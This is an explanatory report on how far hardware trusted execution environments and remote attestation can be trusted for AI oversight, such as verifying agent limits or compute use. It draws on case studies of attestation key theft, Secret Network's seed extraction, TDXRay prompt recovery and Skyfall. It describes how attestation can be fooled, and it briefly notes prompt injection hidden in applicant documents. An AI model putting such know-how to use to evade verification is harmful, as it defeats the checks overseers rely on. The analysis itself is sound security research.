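# How far AI oversight can trust trusted execution environments

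## How attestation works and what AI oversight asks of it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that keeps code and data safe from the rest of the machine and its operators. Processor makers now sell TEEs mainly in server chips, and a typical user is a company that runs its software on a cloud provider's machines. Encryption has long protected such a company's data in storage and on the network, but while a program runs, its data are ordinarily readable in memory, where the provider can see them. A TEE encrypts that memory with keys that stay inside the processor, so the data are readable only within the chip, where the hardware separates the protected program from everything else on the server.

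Remote attestation is the other half of the technology. The hardware signs a statement about the code it has loaded, so that someone can check remotely what the machine is running. This interests people who want to oversee AI because a regulator or business partner can seldom inspect the computer that runs somebody else's AI system, and a signed statement from the processor might replace an inspection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) counts trusted computing among the tools that can make the results of AI systems harder to tamper with, though with "important provisos". These provisos are serious, because attackers have regularly got around the protections in the ten years since they appeared, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

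### Enclaves, confidential VMs and the host

A TEE has to keep out the host, which means the server, its operator and its control software. That software includes the hypervisor, which divides one physical server among several virtual machines (VMs), and the firmware that starts the server. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, consider a misbehaving host a greater threat than an ordinary network attacker because it is on the same physical machine as the protected program and controls most of that program's communication with the hardware.

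Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. For Intel's products, Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, state the assumption that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel behaves honestly during attestation. Outsiders can check little of this because they can see almost nothing of how the chips work inside.

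TEEs come in two main forms, enclaves and confidential VMs. An enclave protects one program or part of one, an approach popularized by Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Developers put only the sensitive part of an application in the enclave, which leaves little code to review but requires a lot of rewriting. A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Existing software runs in a confidential VM without changes, and ANSSI expects most future development to happen there.

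This convenience requires trusting more code. Kisand and Randmets point out that a typical TDX machine contains the Linux kernel and many third-party components, so it is usually harder to audit than an SGX enclave. TDX also relies on a software module, which Intel writes and signs, to stand between the hypervisor and the protected VM. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that version 1.5 of this module is 34,862 lines of code longer than version 1.0. Working at Google with Intel's cooperation, they found one flaw that let a hypervisor take over a protected VM completely and four that leaked the module's own confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five.

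The first version of AMD's design, in 2016, encrypted a VM's memory but assumed an honest operator whose hypervisor might contain bugs. The present design, SEV-SNP, which AMD (2020) described in a white paper, assumes a malicious hypervisor. Its central rule is that a VM reading a private page of memory must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this rule with a table that records who owns each page.

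The GPUs that do most of the computing in AI have their own protection, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. This protection depends on a confidential VM on the server's main processor. Software in that VM must authenticate the GPU and verify its attestation report before sending it any work, so a host that breaks into the VM also compromises the check.

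### From loaded code to a signed report

Attestation has to start with the host because the host controls the server and so loads the code. For a confidential VM, the host copies a starting image into memory. The image arrives unencrypted, so it should contain no secrets, and nobody should trust it yet.

Before the code runs, the TEE takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of what the host has loaded. Changing a single instruction changes the fingerprint. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor measures the position of each page of memory as well as its contents. On Intel's chips, the TDX module measures the initial pages and provides registers where the running VM can record the fingerprints of code it loads later.

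The software inside the VM can then request an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. The report contains the measurement and the security version, a number that shows which fixes the machine has installed. It also has room for data supplied by the software, often the fingerprint of a new public key. A remote user who accepts the report then knows which key belongs to the protected VM and can open an encrypted connection to it. The report can also include a random number chosen by the user, which stops the host from passing off an old report as a new one.

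The hardware signs the report with an attestation key. AMD computes this key from the firmware's version numbers and the chip's root key, a secret fused into the silicon. The computation is one-way, so old firmware cannot work out the key for a newer version. For TDX, Intel's confidential VM technology, an SGX enclave confirms that the report came from the same machine and then signs it. TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, and a failure of SGX can also affect TDX.

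The verifier then decides whether to trust the machine. A chain of certificates links the attestation key to a root certificate that the vendor publishes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) has the verifier check that the signature is valid under that chain, that the measurement matches a list of approved code, and that the random number is fresh. A careful verifier also refuses machines whose security version is too low. It should hand over anything of value, such as the key that decrypts a customer's data, only after the machine passes these checks. A customer can leave the checking to an outside service, but Swidowski and colleagues insist that the customer must keep control of the decision to trust the machine.

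The security version makes it possible to trust a machine again after a flaw is fixed. When Intel repairs a component, it raises that component's security version, and the repaired machine receives a new attestation key that reflects the change. Intel calls this TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the parts whose failure would break the protection.

None of these checks helps if a key leaks. Someone with a copy of an attestation key can use any computer to forge a report, and the certificate chain will still look valid. A stolen root key is worse because, in AMD's design, its holder could also compute the attestation keys for patched versions, so the security version in a report would no longer be evidence that the chip had been patched.

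### What a valid report leaves open

Even if every key is safe, a valid report shows only that a genuine chip, at a stated security version, loaded code with a particular fingerprint. Attestation can show that a machine runs the approved program, but reviewers have to judge whether the program is faulty and should have been approved. ANSSI notes that the technology does not protect an application from weak passwords or ordinary programming errors.

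The attestation report also does not cover what happens after loading. A VM can add memory pages after it starts, and the launch measurement does not include them. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of measured code checks the next piece before running it. According to ANSSI, customers cannot complete such a chain on any current cloud offering for confidential VMs, because the provider supplies the first code that runs and often does not release it for review. The host also still controls the program's outside inputs. Reshetova and Bilbao mention a host that gives a VM the wrong time, or predictable numbers where the software needs random ones.

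The difficulty is larger with AI because a language model's behaviour depends so heavily on its input. Bicakci imagines a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications and wants to prove that it used the declared model and scoring rules. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in the document. The attested system would process them faithfully and still produce a valid report. Bicakci therefore adds a separate filter for such instructions, and claims only that attestation shows that the declared model and rules processed the recorded input.

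The attestation report also doesn't show where the processor is. It can identify the processor's model and even the individual chip, but not the building it is in or the people who can open the case. ANSSI notes that a report on the hardware alone shows only that a TEE produced it "somewhere". A verifier who needs to know that the server is in a guarded data centre has to find out by other means, and the vendors' own documents show why this need is pressing.

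### What the vendors undertake to resist

A threat model is the vendor's list of attackers that a product should withstand. Attacks outside it are "out of scope", which often means that the vendor will not fix them. Intel's and AMD's threat models both include a malicious hypervisor, malicious start-up firmware and other tenants of the same server. Both exclude denial of service, since a host can always switch the machine off.

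They treat physical access quite differently from software. Intel (2026) tabulates the protection that memory receives under SGX and TDX, which run in one of two modes depending on the platform:

| Attack on memory | By software | By physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | Protected | Partly protected |
| Altering the data | Protected | Unprotected in the basic mode, partly protected in the stronger one |
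| Replaying old data | Protected | Unprotected |

"Partly" in the first row means that the encryption hides data from someone who sees the encrypted contents of memory once, for example after pulling out the memory modules, but not necessarily from someone who can watch for longer. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so a longer-term observer may learn to recognise values. SGX on older processors used a specialised encryption engine that, as Kisand and Randmets note, also defended against physical replay. Intel's newer processors protect enclaves with the same general memory encryption that serves TDX, which lacks that defence.

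Intel's descriptions of protection against physical attacks have varied somewhat. The white paper that introduced TDX claimed added defence against "limited forms" of physical attack, including capture and modification of memory traffic, and excluded only replay. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against "simple" physical attacks such as memory probing. A buyer could infer more protection from either passage than the 2026 table supports.

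AMD says more bluntly that attacks on the memory connection of a running machine are out of scope, because they are very complex and require considerable access and resources. SEV-SNP can block some attacks on memory modules removed from the server. AMD also excludes some software attacks, notably side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect traces such as patterns of memory use. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* applies this exclusion to techniques that a malicious hypervisor might use, even though SEV-SNP is meant to protect against such a hypervisor. The white paper opens with a notice that its descriptions are goals and that AMD does not guarantee they will be fully achieved.

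Researchers have read protected memory with an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), notices published afterward on the same day in October, still treated physical attacks as out of scope. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier grants that such attacks need physical access but objects that this is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand.

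Schneier's remark is too strong as a description of what the vendors wrote, since AMD's exclusion dates from 2020. It has more support as a description of what buyers believe, because ANSSI observes that cloud companies often present the technology as equal to running software on one's own premises, including in protection against physical attacks. The difference may be tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large provider has guards, many clients and a reputation to lose, and few customers need to fear that it will wire a device into their server.

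ANSSI nevertheless advises caution, and not only because of physical attacks. It sorts attackers into other tenants, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and manufacturers or those who can coerce them. It recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence against other tenants, but judges the technology "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, even though keeping administrators out is the product's main selling point. It also notes that none of the leading products has gone through a Common Criteria evaluation, the standard international certification of security products, and that no evaluation profile yet exists for this kind of remote protection. It advises customers who distrust their provider to move to one they trust or run their own hardware on premises they control.

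### Two uses and their adversaries

That last piece of advice is of little use to an AI overseer. Oversight exists to check hardware that someone else controls, and whoever controls it may have a reason to cheat.

One proposed use of attestation is to check limits on AI agents, systems that act on their own by calling software tools, sending messages or spending money. An operator may promise to run an agent under runtime limits, which are rules enforced while it works, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted tools. Customers and regulators cannot see whether the limits are still in force. If the code that enforces them runs in a TEE, an attestation report can show that the approved version was loaded. The adversary is the operator, who may want to remove the limits because they cost money or get in the way. The operator controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, chooses when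 to install repairs, and may own the server. A physical attack would be harder to arrange if the server were rented from a large cloud company, so the verifier has good reason to ask where the server is.

The other use is compute verification, which gives a regulator or the parties to an agreement a way to check claims about how AI chips are used. For example, a company or state might declare that it uses a set of chips only to answer users' queries, not to train new models. Here the adversary is the owner of the chips, who may misreport their use and who holds the hardware for years. The owner can open servers in private, practise on spare ones, and wait for researchers to publish a method of attack. A state might also pressure a manufacturer, which both vendors' threat models assume will not happen. An undeclared chip produces no report, and a report describes only the machine that produced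 it, so attestation alone cannot reveal that the chip exists.

A processor's age can also prevent it from passing attestation. Intel stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities once its servicing period ends, and warns that, starting with the next TCB recovery, the processor can no longer obtain a positive attestation result. Parties to an agreement that relied on these results would have to retire working chips on the vendor's schedule or accept machines that the vendor no longer vouches for.

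### The dates that matter

How far attestation can be trusted for either use depends partly on how long flaws stay hidden and how long verifiers keep accepting machines that have them. Five dates describe the history of a flaw.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| First sale | The first affected product goes on sale |
| Report to the vendor | Someone is first known to have told the vendor of the flaw |
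| Publication | The flaw becomes public |
| Fix | The vendor releases a repair, if it releases one |
| Rejection of unrepaired machines | Attestation begins to let verifiers tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones and refuse the latter |

A flaw's undiscovered period runs from the first sale of affected hardware to the first known report to the vendor. For a flaw present in SEV-SNP from the start, the period begins in 2021, when AMD brought the feature to market in its third-generation EPYC server processors, according to slides by AMD's Singh. The 2020 white paper is not the starting point, because nobody could own an affected machine yet. The period can overstate how long a flaw was unknown, since someone who found it earlier and stood to gain from it would have kept quiet.

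The certification gap runs from the publication of an attack until attestation lets verifiers reject unrepaired machines. For oversight, the end of this gap matters more than the date of the fix, because a dishonest operator may prefer the flaw and leave it open until verifiers begin to reject the machine. The gap stays open indefinitely if the vendor declares the attack out of scope and changes nothing.

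Vendors have understandable reasons not to close the gap at once. Intel says that an immediate change of status to "out of date" could cut off a large share of a service's users, and that cloud companies need time to repair a whole fleet. It therefore publishes new verification data on an early schedule and a standard one, and told customers that the two would be twelve months apart. The standard schedule is the default, so a verifier who never changes it may accept unrepaired machines for a year after a verifier on the early schedule starts rejecting them.

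## Secret Network in 2022 and the slow withdrawal of trust from vulnerable machines

Secret Network is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can read the data on most blockchains, but Secret Network promised its users privacy and relied on SGX, Intel's enclave technology, to provide it. In 2022 researchers used a flaw in Intel's processors to obtain the one key that protected all the network's private data. The flaw had already been public for almost two months, but machines that had it were still passing attestation.

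### One key in every enclave

In September 2020 the network launched its private smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. Two years later its market value was about $150 million, according to *SoK*, the paper by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues that describes the break. Users sent encrypted instructions to the network. Each participating computer, or node, decrypted them inside an SGX enclave, ran the contract and stored the result in encrypted form. Every enclave therefore needed the same secret, called the consensus seed, from which the network derived its decryption keys. The seed had never changed, so anyone who obtained it could read the chain's whole history as well as new transactions.

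A new node had to pass attestation to receive the seed. It submitted a report, and the existing nodes checked that Intel had accepted the report, that the measurement matched the approved enclave, and that the hardware had no known unrepaired flaw. They then sent the seed, encrypted so that only the new enclave could open it. The new node kept a sealed copy on disk and did not have to attest again. Nodes that proposed new blocks had to put down a deposit of at least $35,100, but anyone could run an ordinary node, with the seed inside it, by passing attestation.

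The designers limited the damage a broken enclave could cause. Privacy depended entirely on SGX, but agreement on which transactions had happened did not, so a thief with the seed could not issue new coins or, in general, steal funds.

### From a processor flaw to the master key

In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues described a flaw in several recent Intel processors that returned leftover data from inside the chip, which could include the contents of enclaves, to software that should not have seen it. The flaw gave attackers the data directly, whereas earlier leaks, such as Foreshadow in 2018, required them to infer it from side effects. The researchers extracted SGX attestation keys within seconds. Using the flaw required privileged access to the physical machine, so someone renting a virtual machine could not normally do it.

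Intel's *2022.2 IPU* (2022), the advisory published on 9 August, rated the flaw medium severity, partly because an attacker must already have high privileges on the computer. That requirement reduces the risk for most software, but it means little for SGX, which is supposed to protect enclaves from a host that has those privileges from the start.

Many people around Secret Network believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the network's documentation required server hardware and the discoverers had not attacked any processor that met this requirement. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server whose processor met the requirement and had the flaw, registered it on the live network as an ordinary node, and extracted the seed from their own machine. They later learned that the documentation was wrong and that the network also admitted other kinds of computer.

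The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) quotes Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, who called the seed "the master decryption key for the whole network". To avoid reading other people's data, the researchers decrypted only their own transactions and a private digital collectible they had made for the test. They then signed a message with a key derived from the seed as proof and destroyed their copy of the seed. An attacker with the seed could have reconstructed every user's balances and transfers, which the researchers considered the most worrying use of the attack.

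The researchers also extracted their server's attestation key. They conjecture that an attacker with such a key could run a complete node outside SGX and still receive the seed. If so, one vulnerable machine would have been enough to get any number of others past the admission check.

### The dates

The researchers' website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Event | Days from publication |
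|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers report ÆPIC Leak to Intel | 247 before |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | Researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network | 53 |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops registering nodes | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for unaffected types of processor | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Attestation can require the fix on some platforms | 112 |
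| January 2023 | Planned date for popular servers and desktops | At least 145 |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date | 210 |

Borrello and colleagues themselves date their report to 8 December 2021, which would shorten the first interval to 244 days. Whichever date is right, Intel had about eight months to prepare before the public learned of the flaw.

The certification gap was therefore at least 112 days. Intel's original plan, which it changed after the researchers contacted it, would have made the gap 210 days. The network was most exposed in the first 56 days, when the discoverers' attack code was already public and anyone could still buy an affected computer and join.

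Secret Network responded quickly. Its own notice says that the researchers told its developers on 3 October and that the freeze began the next day (Secret Network, 2022). But the freeze kept out all new nodes, including secure ones, because attestation could not yet distinguish repaired machines from unrepaired ones.

### Why vulnerable machines kept passing

When the flaw became public, Intel had a fix ready in new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out a program. An operating system can load microcode, but SGX cannot rely on the operating system, which belongs to the untrusted host. In the attestation scheme that Secret Network used, the processor also derived its keys before the operating system started, so an update loaded later did not change the security version. The new microcode therefore had to be included in the start-up firmware, which the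 maker of the motherboard or computer supplies. Makers have to test firmware separately for each product, because a faulty update can damage the board, and owners usually have to install it by hand.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long this route takes. They downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers (ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI) and searched the files for the microcode that repaired six well-known SGX flaws. They identified roughly 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first repair of one of the flaws on a particular device. The median time from a flaw's publication to its repair ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days.

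The true delays were probably longer. The calculation assumes that every product that could get a patch had one by the end of the survey, and it measures when makers offered updates, not when owners installed them. The researchers also had to rely on the upload dates on the manufacturers' sites, where some old updates had disappeared. By contrast, a study they cite found that 78.8% of security flaws in ordinary software had a fix by the time they became public.

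Manufacturers account for only part of the delay in Secret Network's case, and the rest was Intel's choice. At the survey's median pace, half of a typical maker's products would have had the ÆPIC Leak fix by 30 September, two months before attestation could require it and more than five months before Intel's original date.

Under the older scheme, a verifier sent each attestation report to an Intel service, which returned the machine's status. After each fix, Intel gave unpatched machines a grace period before the service reported them as "out of date". One reason was that the scheme kept machines anonymous, so a company that relied on attestation often did not control the computers it was checking and could not patch them. Intel acknowledges that some of these companies wanted a shorter grace period or none, but its service could apply only one policy to everybody. Secret Network could therefore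 require fully trusted machines and still admit vulnerable ones, because Intel's service continued to report them as trusted during the grace period.

Intel also delayed enforcing a set of fixes that predated those for ÆPIC Leak. It moved the planned start from 19 July 2022 to a date that might be as late as 18 April 2023, citing feedback from partners and unresolved malfunctions on some products.

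Even after enforcement, part of the protection against ÆPIC Leak had to come from the enclave's own software, and Intel states that its attestation service cannot detect whether an enclave includes it. The service therefore marked machines with up-to-date microcode as needing software hardening, and the verifier had to find out from the enclave's developer whether it had been done.

### Whether someone else took the key

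Nobody can establish whether an attacker obtained the seed before the researchers did. The extraction took place on the node operator's own computer and required no contact with the network, so others could not observe it. An operator only had to join before the freeze, which took no special skill, and could then keep the sealed copy of the seed and break it open at any time. SGX.Fail points out that honest operators with affected machines may have unknowingly prepared the attack and could still decide to finish it.

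The network's developers estimated from registration records, which include each node's attestation report, that 4% of the nodes registered before 4 October were potentially vulnerable. The estimate would miss anyone who prepared the attack without leaving a registration on the blockchain, which was also possible. Even 4% was a concern because every node held the same seed, so an attacker needed only one vulnerable node.

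Secret Network read the same records more optimistically. It counted about 20 affected machines that had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and traced nearly all the others to known participants who used similar hardware. It considered the hidden route theoretically possible but implausible, and declared itself "confident that no data leakage has occurred". The evidence does not justify that confidence, because a machine owner's identity is some evidence of their intentions but does not show what happened on the machine, and a count of registrations omits anyone who avoided registering. Van Schaik and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that users should assume all private transactions on the existing chain are compromised.

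The same problem would arise in AI oversight wherever an attested machine holds a lasting secret. Repairing the machine lets verifiers trust it again, but any copy already made of the secret remains useful until someone replaces the secret.

### How the network recovered

After the freeze, the developers worked with Intel and the researchers to keep out vulnerable machines. Attestation reports in the older scheme contained a group number for the processor type and microcode version, but Intel did not publish which number meant what, so the network needed Intel's help to identify the machines to refuse. Its upgrade of 2 November ejected the vulnerable nodes, deleted their secrets and let them return only once they had fixed all known flaws. The network also restricted new nodes to server hardware.

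Replacing the seed was harder because the original design had no easy way to do it. The network eventually moved to a new seed through a hard fork, a rule change that all participants must adopt together. Node operators also erased the old seed, but this could not remove any copies that people chose to keep.

After a later attack on SGX, Secret Network changed its seed again and admitted only nodes run by a listed set of known and trusted operators, so that a forged attestation report would not be enough to join. This is a sound precaution, but it replaces some trust in hardware with trust in particular people, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

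### PowerDVD and the choice to accept outdated machines

Secret Network tried to refuse unsafe machines but could not, whereas CyberLink chose to accept them. CyberLink's video player, PowerDVD, was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on personal computers. It used SGX to keep the disc decryption keys from the computer's owner, who might otherwise copy films.

Van Schaik and colleagues found that PowerDVD worked on machines that Intel's service had marked as out of date. They used Foreshadow, a flaw public since 2018, to extract the attestation keys from one such machine, then signed false attestation reports with them. CyberLink's server accepted their program as a genuine enclave and sent it the disc keys. The researchers then played a disc in a different video player, on a computer without SGX.

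CyberLink had a commercial reason for its choice. Few ordinary film watchers would install new firmware to watch a disc, and Intel had stopped including SGX in newer consumer processors. A strict rule would have shut out many paying customers to stop a few copiers. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that every developer who relies on SGX faces some version of this trade-off after each new flaw. An overseer of AI systems could face similar pressure if refusing outdated machines meant suspending widely used services.

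### What the researchers advise

SGX.Fail mainly recommends planning for the next flaw before it appears. It suggests that a network could freeze registration automatically whenever someone publishes a new SGX vulnerability. It also recommends that developers decide in advance how to remove secrets from machines that received them while still trusted, and that they press Intel for early enforcement. For PowerDVD, the paper proposes giving small groups of users different keys, so that CyberLink could trace a leak to one group and cancel its key without affecting the rest.

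The researchers also recommend defence in depth, with other protections in case SGX fails. In practice this means avoiding a single master key and admitting new participants only by invitation while a known flaw remains unfixed. They regard SGX as a way to make an attack harder and do not advise against using it. Secret Network had told its users that they would lose their privacy if SGX were broken, but had also described most attacks on TEEs as theoretical work confined to research labs. The researchers had needed only a commercially available server for their attack, and they asked Secret Network to correct that impression.

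### Intel's process since 2022

Intel has since removed one of the obstacles Secret Network faced. In the newer scheme, verifiers download signed data on which security versions are current and judge each attestation report themselves, so each verifier can choose its own grace period. Verifiers on the early update schedule can reject unpatched machines on the day a flaw becomes public.

The wait on the default schedule has grown. Beekman (2025), writing in *Act now* for the security company Fortanix, reports that valid versions of this data used to be at most six weeks apart. The gap rose to six months with the March 2024 repairs and to twelve months with the November 2024 repairs. Until April 2025, a verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate could not tell the versions apart, so a host could present the older data and put off repairs for a year without the customer noticing.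 Intel now publishes signed version numbers that reveal the substitution if verifiers check them.

Intel published TDX fixes on 10 February 2026, and its *Platform Security Guidance* sets their default date at 10 February 2027. That gap is 365 days, compared with 112 for the first platforms in 2022. An AI overseer on the early schedule would have to decide how to treat honest operators who cannot comply at once. Some fixes no longer have to go through the motherboard maker, but several from August 2025 still require new start-up firmware.

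## Foreshadow, TDXRay and Skyfall as leaks through the processor

ÆPIC Leak, the flaw used to break Secret Network, is one of many that have made Intel and AMD processors leak data that a TEE should have protected. Memory encryption doesn't prevent these leaks, because a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and the leaks happen inside the chip after decryption.

### How a processor gives data away

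Fetching data from main memory is slow, so each processor core keeps the data it is likely to need next in a cache, a small, fast store on the chip. Cores also save time by working speculatively. Before a core has determined which instruction comes next, or whether a program may read a certain value, it continues on the basis of a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. Other software can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses, since cached data arrive sooner.

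A protected program runs on the same cores as the host's software and shares caches with it. The host also decides when the program runs and what runs beside it, so the host can observe the traces the program leaves far more easily than an ordinary tenant of the same server can.

Some attacks recover the protected data itself, such as a password or a cryptographic key, even if the victim's program was carefully written. The attacker may have to work out each value from timings, as in Foreshadow, but still gets the exact data. Other attacks reveal only which parts of memory a program used and when, and the attacker infers the rest. In the same way, someone who sees which pages of a dictionary a translator opens can guess much of the text.

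Programmers can prevent the inference by writing code that accesses the same memory locations whatever the secret is. If the chip leaks the data itself, they can do little, and the manufacturer usually has to fix the flaw.

### Foreshadow and the theft of attestation keys

Foreshadow, made public on 14 August 2018, recovered the contents of SGX enclaves. Until then, researchers had thought that SGX resisted Meltdown and Spectre, the speculative attacks revealed earlier that year. Foreshadow required only software running on the machine, and not always control of the operating system. It worked on Intel processors that supported SGX and did not depend on a mistake in the enclave's code.

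The most valuable targets were enclaves that Intel had written itself, including the one that signs attestation reports. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted full cryptographic keys from these enclaves and used them to forge attestation responses, so a fake enclave could pass as a genuine one. They estimated that the stolen attestation keys affected millions of devices. A member of the team explained in an account for SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer architecture group, that SGX attestation relies on the same hardware protection that Foreshadow broke.

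A privacy feature made this worse: SGX reports at the time did not identify the machine that signed them, so a verifier could not pick out and refuse a compromised machine. The researchers' website, *Foreshadow*, concludes that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all SGX machines. If reports identified the chip, a verifier could refuse it, but only after learning of the theft.

The team reported the flaw to Intel in January 2018, about seven months before publication. Intel then found two related flaws, which its *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) connects to operating systems and virtualization software. Intel had released new microcode earlier that year, according to its *Resources and Response to Side Channel L1 Terminal Fault*. It also told enclave developers that it would carry out a TCB recovery, which replaces attestation keys. CERT/CC, a centre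 that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advised users to consider replacing the keys of their SGX applications too, in case someone had already stolen them.

In a passage that the security company Anjuna reproduces, Van Bulck and colleagues attribute Foreshadow to a "microarchitectural implementation bug" and say that the design of SGX is as valuable as before. This distinction between design and implementation is fair, since Intel could repair the bug without redesigning SGX. But it is less reassuring to a verifier, who has to rely on the chips Intel actually built and cannot know how many similar bugs remain.

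### SGAxe and a second set of stolen keys

Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues recount in *CacheOut and SGAxe* that the 2018 fixes stopped the known leaks from caches, but that in 2019 researchers found further leaks from small internal buffers that hold data moving within the core. Intel recommended that operating systems overwrite these buffers. The group's CacheOut attack then showed that protected data could still reach a buffer after the overwriting.

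In June 2020 the group extended CacheOut to SGX under the name SGAxe. According to their website, *CacheOut*, they extracted the attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel considered trusted, with all side-channel countermeasures enabled. They then signed their own reports, which Intel's attestation service accepted. They demonstrated this publicly with a Twitter account that would sign a report for anyone who asked, including people without an SGX machine.

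SGAxe affected mainly processors released before the end of 2018, because Intel had partly fixed some later ones while repairing a different flaw. Intel told The Hacker News (2020), a security news site, that new microcode had mitigated the underlying flaw and that the researchers had confirmed this. Intel also had to carry out a TCB recovery to invalidate the old attestation keys, as it had after Foreshadow.

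The researchers knew of no malicious use of either attack, but both were very unlikely to leave traces in ordinary logs. They advised people to be wary of suspicious attestation reports, even valid ones. A verifier would find this advice hard to apply, because an automated check can use little besides the report's validity.

CacheOut also extracted neural network weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from other programs and virtual machines. The weights may be the most valuable thing on an AI company's server. Intel nevertheless rated the flaw medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10.

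### TDXRay and the prompts of a language model

The attacks on SGX recovered the contents of memory. *TDXRay* (2026), by researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German security centre CISPA and Google, shows what an attacker can infer from the way Intel's confidential VMs access memory. The attacker controls the host, as a malicious cloud operator would. TDX prevents this attacker from reading the VM's memory, but the researchers found four new ways to observe which parts of it the VM uses. Together, these gave a detailed record, or trace, of memory accesses by confidential VMs running unmodified software.

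TDXRay used the traces in two attacks. One recovered a secret key from an implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, that looks up values in tables. Cryptographers have long known that such implementations leak, so the result mainly shows that TDX does not stop an old attack.

The other was on a large language model. Before a model can process a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each to a number. The memory locations that the software accesses during this step depend on the text, so the host could infer what the user had typed by watching them. The paper's abstract describes prompt recovery as reliable from a single trace but gives no percentage. That is a demanding standard, because the attack must work without the user sending the same prompt again.

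The attack targeted tokenization rather than the model's own calculations. Tokenization usually runs on the server's main processor, so protecting the GPU would probably not prevent the attack.

Intel's April announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), describes the observations as "architecturally permitted", meaning the processor is working as specified. Intel says that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack by following the company's side-channel guidance, and it announces no change to the hardware or microcode.

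The researchers had anticipated this answer. They observe that most deployments leave side channels out of their threat models, so the problem falls to application developers. These developers lack practical tools even to measure how much their programs leak. As a short-term remedy, the researchers suggest oblivious RAM, which disguises a program's memory accesses to hide which data it is using. They consider it effective, but also call for long-term investment in improving TDX and similar designs.

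### Skyfall and an incomplete repair

On 8 July 2025 AMD disclosed a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in which the timing of instructions could reveal data. It issued mitigations. In the second week of November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, which built on the same flaws and recovered protected data from SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential VM technology.

An AMD processor finds data in its cache quickly by guessing the location from a short tag computed from the address. Different addresses can have the same tag, and the attacks of 2025 exploited these matches among the addresses that ordinary software uses. *SKYFALL*, the team's summary of its work, explains that the processor also computes such tags for physical and internal addresses. This exposed far more sensitive data to attack.

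The existing mitigations also had gaps. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can deliberately make the processor leave part of a VM's saved state in the cache without the usual cleanup. In laboratory tests on AMD's EPYC server processors, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key and the contents of a VM's registers, which hold the values a core is currently working on.

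An attacker needs control of the hypervisor, a threat SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. The disk-key test was somewhat artificial, because the researchers altered the VM's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead advance an unaltered VM in small steps until the key appeared. Skyfall could read the VM's main memory only in a restricted way. On the same processors, the researchers also recovered decrypted microcode updates and data from System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode that the start-up firmware uses.

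AMD gave Skyfall its own vulnerability number and repaired it with microcode dated 12 August, three months before publication. AMD planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November. Customers have to get the update from the maker of their server, the same route that delayed repairs for Secret Network. An operator who wanted to keep the flaw would have an excuse for leaving it unpatched until the maker released the firmware.

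### Who has to repair a leak

Intel and AMD both generally repair a processor that leaks protected contents and leave patterns of memory access to the developer. Intel left TDXRay to developers and AMD repaired its chips after Skyfall, but each company has also responded the other way. Intel issued microcode for Foreshadow and SGAxe. When researchers built a toolkit for measuring side channels in SEV-SNP, AMD gave much the same answer as Intel had given to TDXRay. In *SNPeek*, AMD classes everything the toolkit demonstrated as known and outside the threat model, and recommends that developers avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

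This division is defensible because programs that share a processor will always affect each other's speed to some extent, and removing every such effect would lose much of the benefit of sharing. Developers of cryptographic software already write code whose memory accesses do not depend on the key, so the advice can be followed in at least one field.

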